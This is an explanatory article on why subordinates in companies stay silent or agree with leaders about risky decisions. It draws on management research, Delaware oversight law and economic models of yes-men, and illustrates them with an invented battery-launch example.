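# Yes-men and silence in corporate governance: why subordinates do not challenge leaders about risky decisions

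## Silence, agreement and dissent inside a company

Corporate governance is the system of rules and offices through which shareholders, directors and managers control a company. A company's leaders base their decisions mostly on what others tell them, and subordinates do not always say what they think. Some employees who doubt a risky plan say nothing, some understate their doubts, and some state them plainly and watch the leader go ahead. Management scholars, psychologists and economists have studied all three cases, partly because companies have failed in ways that some of their own staff expected.

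In an invented example, a company that makes home storage batteries has announced a new model for 1 September. In June an engineer on the test team finds that 3 units out of 200 overheat when they charge in a hot room. She tells her manager that she suspects the cooling plate and thinks the company needs eight more weeks of tests to be sure. The manager has heard the launch date repeated in every meeting since the spring. He writes to the executive in charge of products that thermal testing is substantially complete, with some outliers under review. The executive, who has promised retailers the date and wants to keep it, tells the chief executive that testing is on track. In July the board receives a two-page summary that marks the launch green.

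The engineer has the information, the chief executive decides, and the board oversees him. The manager and the product executive have no final say over the launch, but they control most of what the chief executive hears about it.

### Who decides and who oversees

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board, often of about ten directors, which meets several times a year. The board appoints the chief executive, sets his pay and can dismiss him. It also makes some decisions itself, such as whether to buy another large company, but rarely sets a product's launch date. In most listed American companies a majority of the directors are independent, meaning they are not employees and have no material business tie to the company. Their independence gives them some freedom to oppose the chief executive, but it also means they know little about the company's daily work beyond what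 its executives show them.

The chief executive runs the company between board meetings. He proposes its strategy, divides money and staff among its parts, and answers to the board for the results. The top team consists of him and the executives who report directly to him, usually the heads of finance, law, operations and the main product lines. These executives know their own areas better than he does, so they are well placed to correct him. But he chooses them, rates their work and can usually dismiss them.

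The duty to pass information upward is partly a legal one. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, directors have owed a duty of oversight since the *Caremark* ruling of 1996. They breach it if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor the business and so ignore the red flags the system produces, according to the law firm Morris James in *Chancery Dismisses Oversight Claim Based on Board's Response to Red Flags*. In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers, who manage a company from day to day, also owe this duty, because information can reach the directors only through them. The case arose from sexual harassment at the company, and the court let shareholders proceed with a claim against its former head of personnel. Officers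 must report upward credible signs of lawbreaking in their own areas, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers*. In March the court dismissed the claim against the directors because they had responded to the red flags they saw.

These rulings deal mainly with wrongdoing. They largely do not cover lawful decisions that carry a high commercial risk, and for those a board depends on employees and executives being willing to speak up.

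### Voice, silence and the yes-man

Voice means telling someone with the power to act about a problem, doubt or idea concerning work, and silence means knowingly withholding such information (Morrison, 2014, *Employee Voice and Silence*). Someone who has no such information is not silent in this sense. If the battery engineer had never run the hot-room test, she would not have known about the fault, and a manager who urged her to speak freely would have learned nothing. Morrison's 2022 review, *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later*, leaves out whistleblowing to people outside the company, so findings from this research mostly concern speech within it.

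Dissent is voice that opposes a decision or plan the leader favours. An engineer who proposes better packaging is using voice without dissenting, but asking the chief executive to move a launch date he favours is dissent.

Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003) argued in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* that voice and silence are separate behaviours, so more of one does not necessarily mean less of the other. Later evidence supports them. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found an average correlation of −0.15 between the two, where perfect opposites would give −1. An engineer can offer four suggestions about packaging in a meeting without mentioning that the product overheats. A lively discussion is therefore weak evidence that people are raising important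 concerns.

A yes-man is a subordinate who shifts his stated opinion towards what he thinks his superior believes, and he may talk a great deal. The battery company's manager is one if he thought the fault serious but called it an outlier because the chief executive wanted to keep to the date. People also use the term more loosely. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) quote a man in information systems who raised a concern about some policies and was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He said he could not risk losing his job and had gone into "a detached mode" that made him a "yes man". His behaviour is closer to silence than to flattery, although a superior might find it hard to tell either from real agreement.

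Psychological safety is a shared belief in a team that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or disagreeing, without punishment. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) distinguished it from closeness, since members of a close team may be less willing to challenge one another. In the extreme case, groupthink, the wish for agreement overrides the appraisal of alternatives. She also distinguished psychological safety from permissiveness and constant cheerfulness. In her earlier study of a hospital, a nurse in one team said that the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake, while a nurse in another team said, "You get put on trial!"

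Edmondson then measured the belief in 51 work teams at a manufacturing company. Teams that held it more strongly showed more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help and talking about errors, and this behaviour accounted for the link between safety and team performance. The study covers one company and shows an association, so it cannot establish that safety came first. It does suggest that the belief is shared within a team and can differ between teams. In the battery company, the engineer may feel safe among her fellow testers while the product executive does not feel safe in the chief executive's weekly meeting.

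### Three questions about a failed decision

When a decision turns out badly, it helps to ask first whether anyone knew about the risk, then whether they told the person deciding, and then whether that person acted on the warning.

Suppose no one charged the battery in a hot room before the launch, so the company discovered the overheating only afterward. More approachable managers would not have helped, because employees did not know about the problem. The company needed better tests, an outside inspector, or an engineer who had worked with this type of cell before.

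In the story as first told, the engineer told her manager about her doubt, but it went no further, so the person deciding did not hear of it. Training her to be braver would be wasted effort, because she had already spoken up. The company might instead look at how it rewards managers for meeting dates, how many people rewrite a test report before it reaches the top, and whether she has another way to reach the chief executive. If she had kept the result to herself, the person deciding would still not have heard of it, but the company would have to start with her reasons for saying nothing.

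If the executive shows the chief executive the full test results and he still keeps the launch date, more voice from below would add little, because he has already heard the doubt. He can act on the warning without delaying the launch, for example by ordering a check of the cooling plate and learning that a software limit on charging removes the danger. If he instead remarks that engineers always want more time and turns to the next item, he has not acted on it, and someone else needs the power to stop him. That is usually the board, so the same questions apply to the directors, namely whether anyone told them and whether they did anything about it. The two breaches of oversight in Delaware law correspond to these questions, since a board that sets up no reporting system keeps itself from being told, and one that ignores red flags fails to act.

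Investigators tend to recommend the wrong remedy when they don't first ask whether anyone knew about the problem, and then whether anyone reported it. A company that responds to every failure by encouraging employees to speak up has assumed, without checking, that someone knew and no one said so.

### Where the ideas come from

The term voice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines what customers and members do when a firm or other organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain to the people in charge, which he called voice. Departures alone show managers that something is wrong but not what it is. Loyalty, in Hirschman's account, is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and gives them a reason to try complaining first. He also warned that when exit is easy, the people who care most about quality may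 leave first, and the organisation then loses its most useful critics.

Many dissatisfied employees neither leave nor speak up. Milliken and colleagues note that later research on Hirschman's scheme found that people often stay silent even when they could speak. The psychologist Leon Festinger had remarked as early as 1950 that hierarchy restrains people at the bottom from criticising those at the top. Morrison and Milliken (2000) made this the centre of a theory in *Organizational silence*. They wanted to explain why withholding concerns becomes normal across a whole workforce, which one employee's timidity cannot explain.

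In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their argument, Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence to managers' fear of negative feedback and to beliefs that managers hold without stating them. Managers find negative feedback less credible and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. They also believe that employees look after themselves, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers who think this way let few people make decisions, build few channels for upward communication, and attribute objections to self-interest or a failure to understand. Employees notice this, talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless. They may overestimate the danger. If a colleague opposes a plan and then misses a promotion for some other reason, the rest of the office hears that she was punished for objecting. Top managers, meanwhile,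 hear no objections and may mistake the silence for consensus.

Morrison and Milliken assembled their theory from earlier research, and they offer only modest figures on how common silence is. In a trade-magazine survey of 845 line managers, 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees, of whom 34 had at least once felt unable to raise something they thought important, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. About a third had kept quiet about how the organisation worked or performed. One man at a non-profit organisation said that when there were holes in the research, staff generally said nothing to the project directors. All 40 came from part-time MBA classes at one university and had volunteered for a study of speaking up. They had been in their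 jobs for an average of four years, so "at least once" is a low bar. The experience is plainly common, but the interviews do not establish how often the thing withheld would have changed a decision.

### When agreement is reasonable

Morrison and Milliken count the belief that top management always knows best among the errors that produce silence. Top management certainly doesn't always know best, but a leader often knows more about the decision as a whole than any one subordinate. The battery engineer has seen 200 units in one laboratory. The chief executive may have a supplier's report on the same cooling plate, an estimate of what a recall would cost, and a warning from the finance chief that the company will run short of cash if it misses the autumn season. A manager who knows that his superior has seen all this, and becomes less worried as a result, has good grounds for changing his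 mind. Unlike a yes-man, he has changed his belief as well as his words, though a colleague across the table cannot see the difference.

A firm also has to carry out its decisions. If everyone who lost an argument over a launch reopened it each week, the company would launch nothing, not even sound products. Employees therefore have reason to argue hard before a decision and then work for the plan even if they opposed it. That reason weakens when new information arrives. An engineer who agreed in June to a September launch but sees ten more units overheat in August should warn her superiors again.

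Van Dyne and colleagues sorted silence by motive into resignation, self-protection and concern for others, the last of which includes keeping a confidence or sparing a colleague. They also proposed, as an idea for later research to test, that onlookers misread the motives for silence more often than the motives for speaking up, because a silent person gives them so little to go on. This is plausible, and the mistake can run in both directions. A chief executive may take silence in a meeting for support, while an investigator who reads the minutes after the company has failed may take it for intimidation. Silence alone proves neither, so the investigator needs evidence of what the people in the meeting believed at the time, such as a test log, a draft that someone toned down, or a message to a friend in another department.

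## How an employee decides whether to speak up

An employee who doubts a leader's plan may change it by speaking up, but doing so may also hurt her. Milliken and colleagues liken her choice to a calculation of subjective expected utility, in which a person multiplies how much each outcome matters to her by how likely she thinks it is. Hardly anyone writes this calculation out, but it is useful because it separates reasons for silence that look alike from the outside and need different remedies.

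### The engineer's calculation

On this account an employee speaks up when

p × V > q × C

where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, V is the value of that change to her, q is the chance of punishment and C is what the punishment would cost her.

Suppose the battery engineer has seen her manager describe thermal testing as substantially complete. She could write to the chief executive, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her message would delay the launch. A delay would spare her months of recall work, which she values at $20,000, so her expected gain is $2,000. She also sees a 10 per cent chance that her manager would take offence and block her next promotion, which is worth $100,000 to her over her career. Her expected loss of $10,000 is larger than her expected gain, so she keeps quiet.

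Customers have much more at stake than the engineer. The company expects to sell 50,000 batteries, and owners will charge 5,000 of them in hot rooms. At the test rate of 3 in 200, 75 of those will overheat, and if each does $40,000 of damage on average, the total is $3 million. A delay would prevent that damage but cost the company $1 million in lost sales, so its net value to other people is $2 million, and a 10 per cent chance of it is worth $200,000. That is twenty times the engineer's expected career loss, but she bears that whole loss herself and receives almost none of the benefit. Even if she buys one of the batteries, her share of the damage is $60, so a 10 per cent chance of preventing it is worth only $6 to her.

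Most people care somewhat about strangers, and the calculation can include that concern. If the engineer thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of changing the decision, modest concern is enough: speaking is worthwhile once she values each dollar of net benefit to others at more than 4 cents to herself. If she thinks the chance is 1 in 200, the threshold rises to 99 cents. Futility, the belief that speaking would change nothing, therefore weakens her moral reasons for speaking as well as her selfish ones. Fear leaves those reasons intact but increases the personal risk they have to outweigh.

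These probabilities are the employee's guesses, and emotion can distort them. Milliken and colleagues cite research in which frightened people more easily recalled information that matched their fear. An engineer who remembers one colleague whose career stalled, and forgets three who objected and suffered no harm, may put the chance of punishment at 30 per cent instead of 10. Her expected loss triples even though nothing in the company has changed.

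Some evidence suggests that the personal risk employees expect affects whether they speak up. *The Courage to Be Candid*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, found that the more courage people thought an act required, the less often it happened. This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, since people may call an act brave because they rarely see it.

### Fear and futility

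Of the 40 people whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed, 12 said they stayed silent for fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers, and 11 for fear of damaging a working relationship. Ten gave futility as a reason, and nine gave fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. Many people gave several reasons, so these numbers cannot be added together. Whether fear or futility was more common in these interviews depends on whether a bad reputation counts as a punishment.

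Some interviewees described the practical consequences of a bad reputation. One woman at a financial services firm said that once colleagues label someone difficult to work with, "it's very, very difficult to get any work done". Milliken and colleagues built a tentative model from such remarks. An employee with the label loses credibility, colleagues stop including her in discussions and cooperate less, her work suffers, and the poorer work then seems to confirm the label. This can happen without anyone dismissing or demoting her. The model describes what employees expect, and the interviews cannot establish how often it comes true.

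In larger surveys, employees tend to cite futility more often than fear as a reason for staying silent. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26 per cent of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile, and 20 per cent because they feared personal consequences, according to figures from the management researcher Ethan Burris that Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) reproduces. A BusinessDay article on the Cornell data gives the sample as 439 full-time employees. If both percentages refer to that sample, the gap between them is about 26 people. In a large multinational corporation, Burris and his co-researchers found that futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor. Rosen's *Encouraging Voice Over Time* also cites a 2022 meta-analysis, which pools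 the results of earlier studies, as some evidence that apathy may be more common than fear.

Surveys of this kind depend on what people say about their own motives, and futility may be easier to admit than fear. An employee who says that her boss never listens is criticising the boss rather than confessing something about herself.

Morrison's 2022 review of 158 papers complicates the ranking. She gives particular weight to the work of Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, who also found that how much people speak up depends most on whether they expect to have an impact, while how much they withhold depends most on whether they feel safe. A chief executive who visibly acts on suggestions might therefore receive many more of them and still not hear about the overheating. Morrison also covers a study of 33 countries, in which employees in cultures that accept large differences in power reported more silence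 out of resignation and concern for others, but no more out of fear. This suggests that steep hierarchy leads to silence mainly because people come to see objecting as pointless or unkind.

A promise of confidentiality may help the battery company's engineer if she is afraid of her manager, but not if she thinks the launch date is beyond discussion. In that case, she needs to see the chief executive move a date because of a test result.

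### When colleagues also know

Four other testers may have seen the same three batteries overheat. If the engineer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that one of them will report it, her own message matters only 20 per cent of the time, so the chance that she changes the decision falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If all five reason this way, the chief executive hears from none of them, although each expected someone else to write. Management researchers call this the voice bystander effect.

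The interviews by Milliken and colleagues do not clearly show that employees stay silent because they expect someone else to speak. Of the 34 people who had felt unable to raise an issue, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about it too. But they also said that those colleagues felt uncomfortable about raising it, so they had little reason to expect anyone else to speak. A woman at an internet consulting firm said that everybody knew there was a problem, that people did not speak up because they thought it would make no difference, and that many of them quit. Her colleagues were probably not waiting for one another to speak, since they seem to have believed that speaking up was futile.

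Speaking up can also be easier in a group. Five testers who sign one message are harder to dismiss as complainers than one, and Rosen cites research in which a colleague's public support made an idea look better. Yet people often take their doubts to colleagues instead of to anyone who could act on them. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) examined 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions, which are customer-owned banks. Units performed better when employees brought problems and ideas to the unit's leader, and worse when employees took them to co-workers with little power to change anything. The researchers measured performance after a time lag, which strengthens the finding, although staff in a badly run unit also have more to complain about.

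### Rules that people bring to work

Some employees stay quiet without weighing anything up. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argued that people hold taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In the first of four studies, they interviewed employees at a large corporation and found that such beliefs lay behind their reluctance to offer even suggestions that would have helped the company. They then surveyed people elsewhere to see whether they held the same beliefs. In the last two studies, they developed questionnaire measures of five beliefs and showed that these helped to predict silence even after accounting for its known causes.

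Sample questionnaire statements appear in Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”*, and each belief would bear on the battery engineer's choice.

| Belief | How the engineer might apply it |
|---|---|
| People who made a plan identify with it and take offence at criticism | The product executive promised retailers the date, so he will hear a doubt about it as an attack on him |
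| One needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem | She has three failures, a suspicion about the cooling plate and no repair to offer |
| One should not bypass the boss | If she raises the fault with him while his superiors are listening, he will look bad |
| One should not embarrass the boss in public | If she has not warned him beforehand, she should not mention the fault in the team meeting |
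| Speaking up harms a career | People who want promotion are careful about pointing out what could be better |

Detert and Edmondson suggested that people learn such rules from parents, teachers and sports coaches long before they have a manager, which helps explain why they stay silent even under a tolerant one. Knoll, Neves and colleagues explain in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that once people have acquired an implicit theory, they no longer deliberately test it. The engineer's manager may welcome the hot-room result, but if she never brings him bad news, she never finds that out. If asked, she might readily agree that she believes in not embarrassing the boss, but she does not notice that belief influencing her when she closes her notebook and lets the meeting end. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees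 keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson observed that reluctance to speak up sometimes does not feel like intense fear. Instead, "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".

A company may be able to influence habits that its staff learned at school. Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations and found that members of the same team, and of the same organisation, tended to hold similar beliefs about the danger of criticism. Where a team manager was more open, employees held weaker beliefs that criticism is dangerous and had weaker related motives for silence. The study did not follow people over time, so it could not show that an open manager had changed anyone's beliefs. Employees who already believe that criticism is dangerous may also see their managers as less open.

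When a questionnaire asks the same employee about both her beliefs and her silence, a gloomy mood can affect all her answers and make the link between the two look stronger than it is. Asking supervisors about the silence instead would not solve this, because they cannot rate what an employee keeps from them.

### What a manager can change

Employees speak up more when a boss's behaviour suggests he is willing to act on what they tell him. Detert, Burris and colleagues drew this conclusion from several earlier studies, including a 2007 study by Detert and Burris. Tolerance alone encourages employees less. A manager who thanks an engineer warmly and then does nothing has made her less afraid to speak up but confirmed her belief that it is pointless.

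Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, since a manager may become open because his staff bring him good ideas. Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan therefore combined a laboratory experiment with two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. They found that people who feel powerless are more likely to withhold what they know. The effect was much smaller among people who saw their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*. An experiment gives better evidence about causes than a survey, but its participants don't risk their income or a promotion by speaking up.

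Edmondson's 1999 study of psychological safety has a different strength, which is that it used outside ratings of each team as well as the team's own answers. At an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, 427 people completed her survey, and two or three managers from outside each team rated how well that team learned and performed. The outside ratings matter because a contented team might give itself high marks for everything.

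Edmondson expected people to reveal errors more readily if they believed that their teammates would not reject them and that the team could make good use of the information. She called the second belief team efficacy, and it resembles the opposite of futility. Yet once she controlled for psychological safety, team efficacy had no association with learning behaviour. This result fits poorly with the surveys in which futility outranks fear, but it does not contradict them, because a test team may be sure that it can fix a cooling plate and also sure that head office will not give it the eight weeks.

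A direct manager also controls only part of what his staff believe about speaking up. Detert and Linda Treviño conducted 89 interviews in four units of a large American technology company. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* reports that when employees explained these beliefs, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. The battery engineer may trust her manager completely and still say nothing, because she has heard how the product executive treated the last person who questioned a date.

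### What happens to people who speak

According to Rosen's summary of the research, managers respond better to employees who speak up if they regard them as expert, credible or high in status. Morrison notes that supervisors give higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees do it more often. A junior tester is therefore less likely to change the decision than a senior one with the same overheating data. Most American employees also work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for nearly any reason.

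What employees say also matters. According to Rosen, those who present a solution along with a problem receive better performance ratings, and those who often put forward poor ideas come to seem incompetent. So employees are partly right to believe they need data or a solution before speaking. But Rosen also reports that managers can make more use of ideas raised early in a project. An engineer who waits until she has proved that the cooling plate is at fault may have strong evidence only in late August, when the batteries are already in the retailers' warehouses.

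Opposing a superior appears to carry more risk than offering ideas. Cambridge Judge Business School describes an ongoing study of 138 pairs of employees and co-workers in Belgium. Employees whom co-workers rated higher on "constructive resistance" towards supervisors reported more abusive behaviour from their supervisor, such as ridicule, rudeness or the silent treatment. Because the two ratings came from different people, one person's mood cannot explain the link. It remains unclear which causes which, because supervisors may punish resistance, but employees may also resist supervisors who already treat them badly.

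Employees speak up more after a manager accepts their ideas and less after he rejects them, according to research that Rosen cites. They are more willing to try again if he explains the refusal considerately. A refusal without an explanation lowers the engineer's estimate of the chance that speaking up will change anything, which makes her less likely to raise a concern on the next project, even if she is right.

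Famous whistleblowers are a poor guide to these risks. In 2002 *Time* magazine named Sherron Watkins of the energy company Enron, Cynthia Cooper of the telecommunications company WorldCom and Coleen Rowley of the FBI its Persons of the Year for speaking up to their bosses. The public learns such names when the wrongdoing is grave and the story reaches the press, a court or a legislature. If a manager had read the battery engineer's note, checked the cooling plate and delayed the launch, no newspaper would have reported it. Famous cases leave out these successes, which makes speaking up look more dangerous and less effective than it often is. They also leave out people who objected, lost a promotion and never told a reporter, which makes speaking up look safer.

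Milliken and colleagues write that whistleblowers typically suffer in their careers and personal lives, but their interviews did not test this. The claim also does not apply directly to an engineer who asks her own chief executive for eight more weeks, since she accuses nobody of a crime and reports nothing outside the company. The standard questionnaires in research on everyday speaking up at work leave out fraud, harassment and other misconduct, and Morrison regards this as the field's most serious blind spot. To measure the risk of speaking up, researchers would have to identify everyone in a company who knew about a problem, including those who said nothing, and track what happened to them.

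## How pay and promotion reward agreement

An employee can lose money by reporting honestly even if nobody would punish her for it. Her pay and promotion usually depend on what a superior thinks of her work, and he may think better of it when she reaches the conclusion he expected. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this incentive to agree can come from a firm's need to make people work hard, even if the superior is neither vain nor vindictive.

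The theory applies to jobs in which superiors must judge performance because they cannot simply count units sold or made. Such jobs are common. In a later review of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) noted that the typical worker makes an effort in hope of a promotion, raise or bonus, which superiors usually grant at their discretion.

### Paying for a match

Suppose the battery company wants to know how many of every thousand batteries customers will return in the first year. The engineer can test thoroughly or run a few quick checks, and her manager, who has a rougher estimate of his own, cannot tell which she has done. The company sets bonuses long before it has a year of returns, so it can compare her estimate only with the manager's. Because both are estimating the same number, thorough testing will usually bring her estimate closer to his, so a bonus for being close to his estimate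 rewards thorough testing.

The trouble starts when the engineer has some idea of what her manager thinks. The bonus then also rewards any effort she puts into learning the manager's opinion, which is a waste to a manager who wants a good estimate. The economist Robin Hanson makes this point in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that sets out the steps of the model.

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how far this can shift her report. Assume that before anyone investigates, all return figures seem equally likely. The engineer's tests have an error variance (the average squared error) of 1, and the manager's estimate has an error variance of 4. The engineer has picked up a hint of his estimate from his remarks, and the hint adds a further error variance of 1. Her tests indicate 10 returns per thousand, and the hint indicates that he expects 4.

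To combine two pieces of evidence, she should weight each by the inverse of its error variance. If she wants to estimate the true number of returns, her own finding has an error variance of 1 and the hint has an error variance of 5, because the hint contains the manager's error as well as her uncertainty about what he thinks. If she wants to predict the manager's estimate, the hint has an error variance of only 1, and her own finding has one of 5 because it differs from his estimate by her error and his combined.

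| What she is estimating | Weight on her finding (10) | Weight on the hint (4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true number of returns | 5/6 | 1/6 | 9 |
| The manager's estimate | 1/6 | 5/6 | 5 |

She believes that customers will return about 9 batteries per thousand, but the report that earns her the largest expected bonus is 5.

Her dislike of misreporting may hold her back, in which case her report depends on the size of the bonus. If moving away from her honest 9 bothers her as much as losing bonus money for missing the manager's estimate by the same distance, she reports 7. If the company triples the bonus, she reports 6.

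### What the company loses

The manager may suspect that she shades her reports and try to undo it. If he knows the weights, he can recover her finding by multiplying her report by 6 and subtracting 5 times his own estimate. With a report of 5 and an estimate of 4, this gives 6 × 5 − 5 × 4 = 10. The method works only if she guessed his estimate correctly. If she thought he expected 4 returns but he really expects 5, he gets 5 instead of 10, and if he really expects 3, he gets 15. His own estimate has an error variance of 4. Her honest finding would cut that to 0.8, but her shaded report cuts it only to about 3.5, even after he corrects for the shading as well as he can.

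The hint also weakens her reason to investigate. Suppose quick checks give her an error variance of 9. Without the hint, thorough testing reduces the expected squared gap between her report and the manager's estimate from 13 to 5. With the hint, she can match his estimate fairly well with either method, and thorough testing reduces the expected squared gap only from 0.93 to 0.83. To give her the same incentive as before, the company would have to make her bonus more than eighty times as sensitive to the gap.

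If the company instead pays her a flat salary and she runs only the quick checks, she has no bonus to gain by shading her figure. Her careless but honest figure reduces the manager's error variance to about 2.8, so he learns more from it than from the shaded report of an engineer who tested thoroughly. The comparison would reverse if her quick checks were nearly worthless, with an error variance above 26. Prendergast's general result is that stronger incentives increase effort but reduce honesty, so a firm may do better without incentive pay. He also expected firms with this problem to centralise more of their decisions, which fits the example because the manager gains so little from the shaded report that he might as well rely on himself.

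Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that a firm has to choose between effort and honesty. They show that under a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both makes an effort and tells the truth. In the example, such a contract could have the company ask the engineer for her finding and her guess at the manager's view, calculate the prediction of 5 itself, and pay her according to how close that prediction comes to the manager's estimate. She would then gain nothing by misstating either number. But the company would have to know how reliable each number is, and she would have to write down what she thinks her manager wants to hear.

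### When the company learns the truth

The problem shrinks if the company can wait a year and then pay the bonus according to how close her report came to the actual returns. Her best report is then 9.

Waiting is difficult too, because she may have left by then, or returns may rise for an unrelated reason, such as a courier dropping a shipment. A warning can also prevent the failures that would have proved it right. If the company repairs the cooling plate because she reported 9, customers may return only 2 batteries per thousand, and she looks like an alarmist. Shares in the company also reward her for results, but the whole company's results hardly depend on the accuracy of one report.

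It also matters whether a superior can see the results of a subordinate's decisions. In the economist Andrea Prat's model of an expert who acts for an employer, only information about the expert's actions, not their results, can hurt the employer, because it can lead the expert to do what people expect of a capable one. A chief executive who reviews the engineer's recommendation in December, with no returns to compare it with, sees only what the engineer did.

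### Promotion contests

A promotion usually goes to one of several candidates, so each has to look better than the others. Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, modelled employees who gather information for an investment decision while they compete for promotion. This competition can turn them into yes-men if their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later.

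A rougher calculation, separate from their model, shows why both conditions matter. A manager is 80 per cent sure that the cooling plate is sound. He has to promote one of two testers, and he gives each an even chance of being good. Good testers diagnose a plate correctly 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 60 per cent. One tester reports that the plate is sound and the other that it is faulty. If the manager takes both reports as honest and reasons correctly, he should now put the chance of being good at 52 per cent for the tester who agreed with him and 28 per cent for the one who disagreed, so he promotes the one who agreed. If he had started with no opinion about the plate, the two would have tied. If the plate had failed before he chose, the chances would have been 20 per cent for the tester who agreed and 60 per cent for the one who disagreed. A tester who foresees this, and expects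 no failure before the promotion, has a reason to call the plate sound whatever her tests show.

The remedies that Nyman and Cummins derive include individual contracts in place of a contest, a larger pay rise for the winner, and a committee to evaluate candidates, which dilutes any one supervisor's opinion. The larger pay rise is hard to reconcile with Prendergast's case for flat pay, so a company should be wary of assuming that a remedy from one model works in the other. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, the version published in 2013, Nyman and Cummins add that the threat of yes-man behaviour can push employees' effort to gather information either to zero or above the efficient level.

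Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, warn that having someone check the ratings managers give can itself create yes-men. In their theory, firms instead use blunter methods, such as making pay less sensitive to performance, tying wages to jobs, and allocating rewards by bureaucratic rules.

Promotion can also fill the upper ranks with people who agree sincerely. *Beetles, Biased Promotions, and Persistence of False Belief*, by Akerlof and Michaillat, presents a theory in which people who have already been promoted somewhat favour candidates who share their beliefs, which can allow false beliefs to survive. The paper mainly applies the theory to tenured scientists, but the same could happen in the battery company if executives who trust the cooling plate promote engineers who trust it too. None of those engineers would be a yes-man, and a bonus for honesty would not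 change their advice because they would already be saying what they believe.

Ambition can also lead employees to disagree. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only the employee knows how accurate her information is, she may defy an instruction so that others will think she is capable. A leader who admires independence may therefore hear objections that the evidence does not support.

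### Advisers who disagree

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied what a leader gains from an adviser who disagrees with him. In their model, the leader and adviser want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about the facts, and each knows what the other believes. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence, and she can withhold but not falsify what she finds. Her pay does not depend on her effort or her findings.

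Suppose the product executive expects 4 returns per thousand and the engineer expects 6. They are equally confident, and a new test would be as reliable as either opinion, so each would move halfway towards its result. The engineer expects the test to show about 6, which would move the executive from 4 to 5, closer to her own estimate. If she already agreed with him, she would expect the test, on average, to leave his estimate unchanged. She therefore has more reason to run the test when she disagrees. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive.

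She may not share the result, however. If the test shows 3, her own estimate would be 4.5, but the executive's would fall from 4 to 3.5. She would rather leave his at 4, so she keeps the result to herself. An executive who understands this will take her silence as a sign of a low result and lower his estimate anyway. She can counter that suspicion only by showing him evidence, so she has another reason to look for some.

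Che and Kartik conclude that a leader who can choose his adviser should pick one who disagrees with him at least slightly. When the disagreement is small, the adviser withholds almost no evidence and still works appreciably harder than one who agrees. An adviser who instead wants a slightly different outcome, for instance because a delay would suit her department, may be no better than one who agrees, because she also withholds evidence but has no reason to expect the facts to persuade him. Letting the adviser decide does not always help either, since an engineer who sets the figure herself has nobody left to persuade and may investigate less.

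These benefits depend on how the leader pays his adviser. If the executive also bases the engineer's bonus on how closely her report matches his estimate, she will report 5 again.

### Would markets remove yes-men?

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, objected that the market corrects the problem because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. He argued that the real problem is in government, where losses do not automatically lead to correction.

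In Prendergast's model, firms tolerate conformity because they need employees to make an effort and cannot observe the truth themselves. Their rivals face the same difficulty, so a firm can survive with yes-men as long as its competitors have them too. Competition probably removes some of the worst cases, but bankruptcy comes too late to protect customers already harmed by a faulty product, such as a battery that overheats.

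Hanson's objection, that bosses who have yes-men typically make their opinions clear, is harder to answer. In the model, a boss who reveals his estimate before the engineer starts work removes her reason to investigate. In the example, if she knew for certain that he expected 4, she would report 4, and he would learn nothing. He should therefore hide his opinion until the last moment and discourage his staff from comparing notes.

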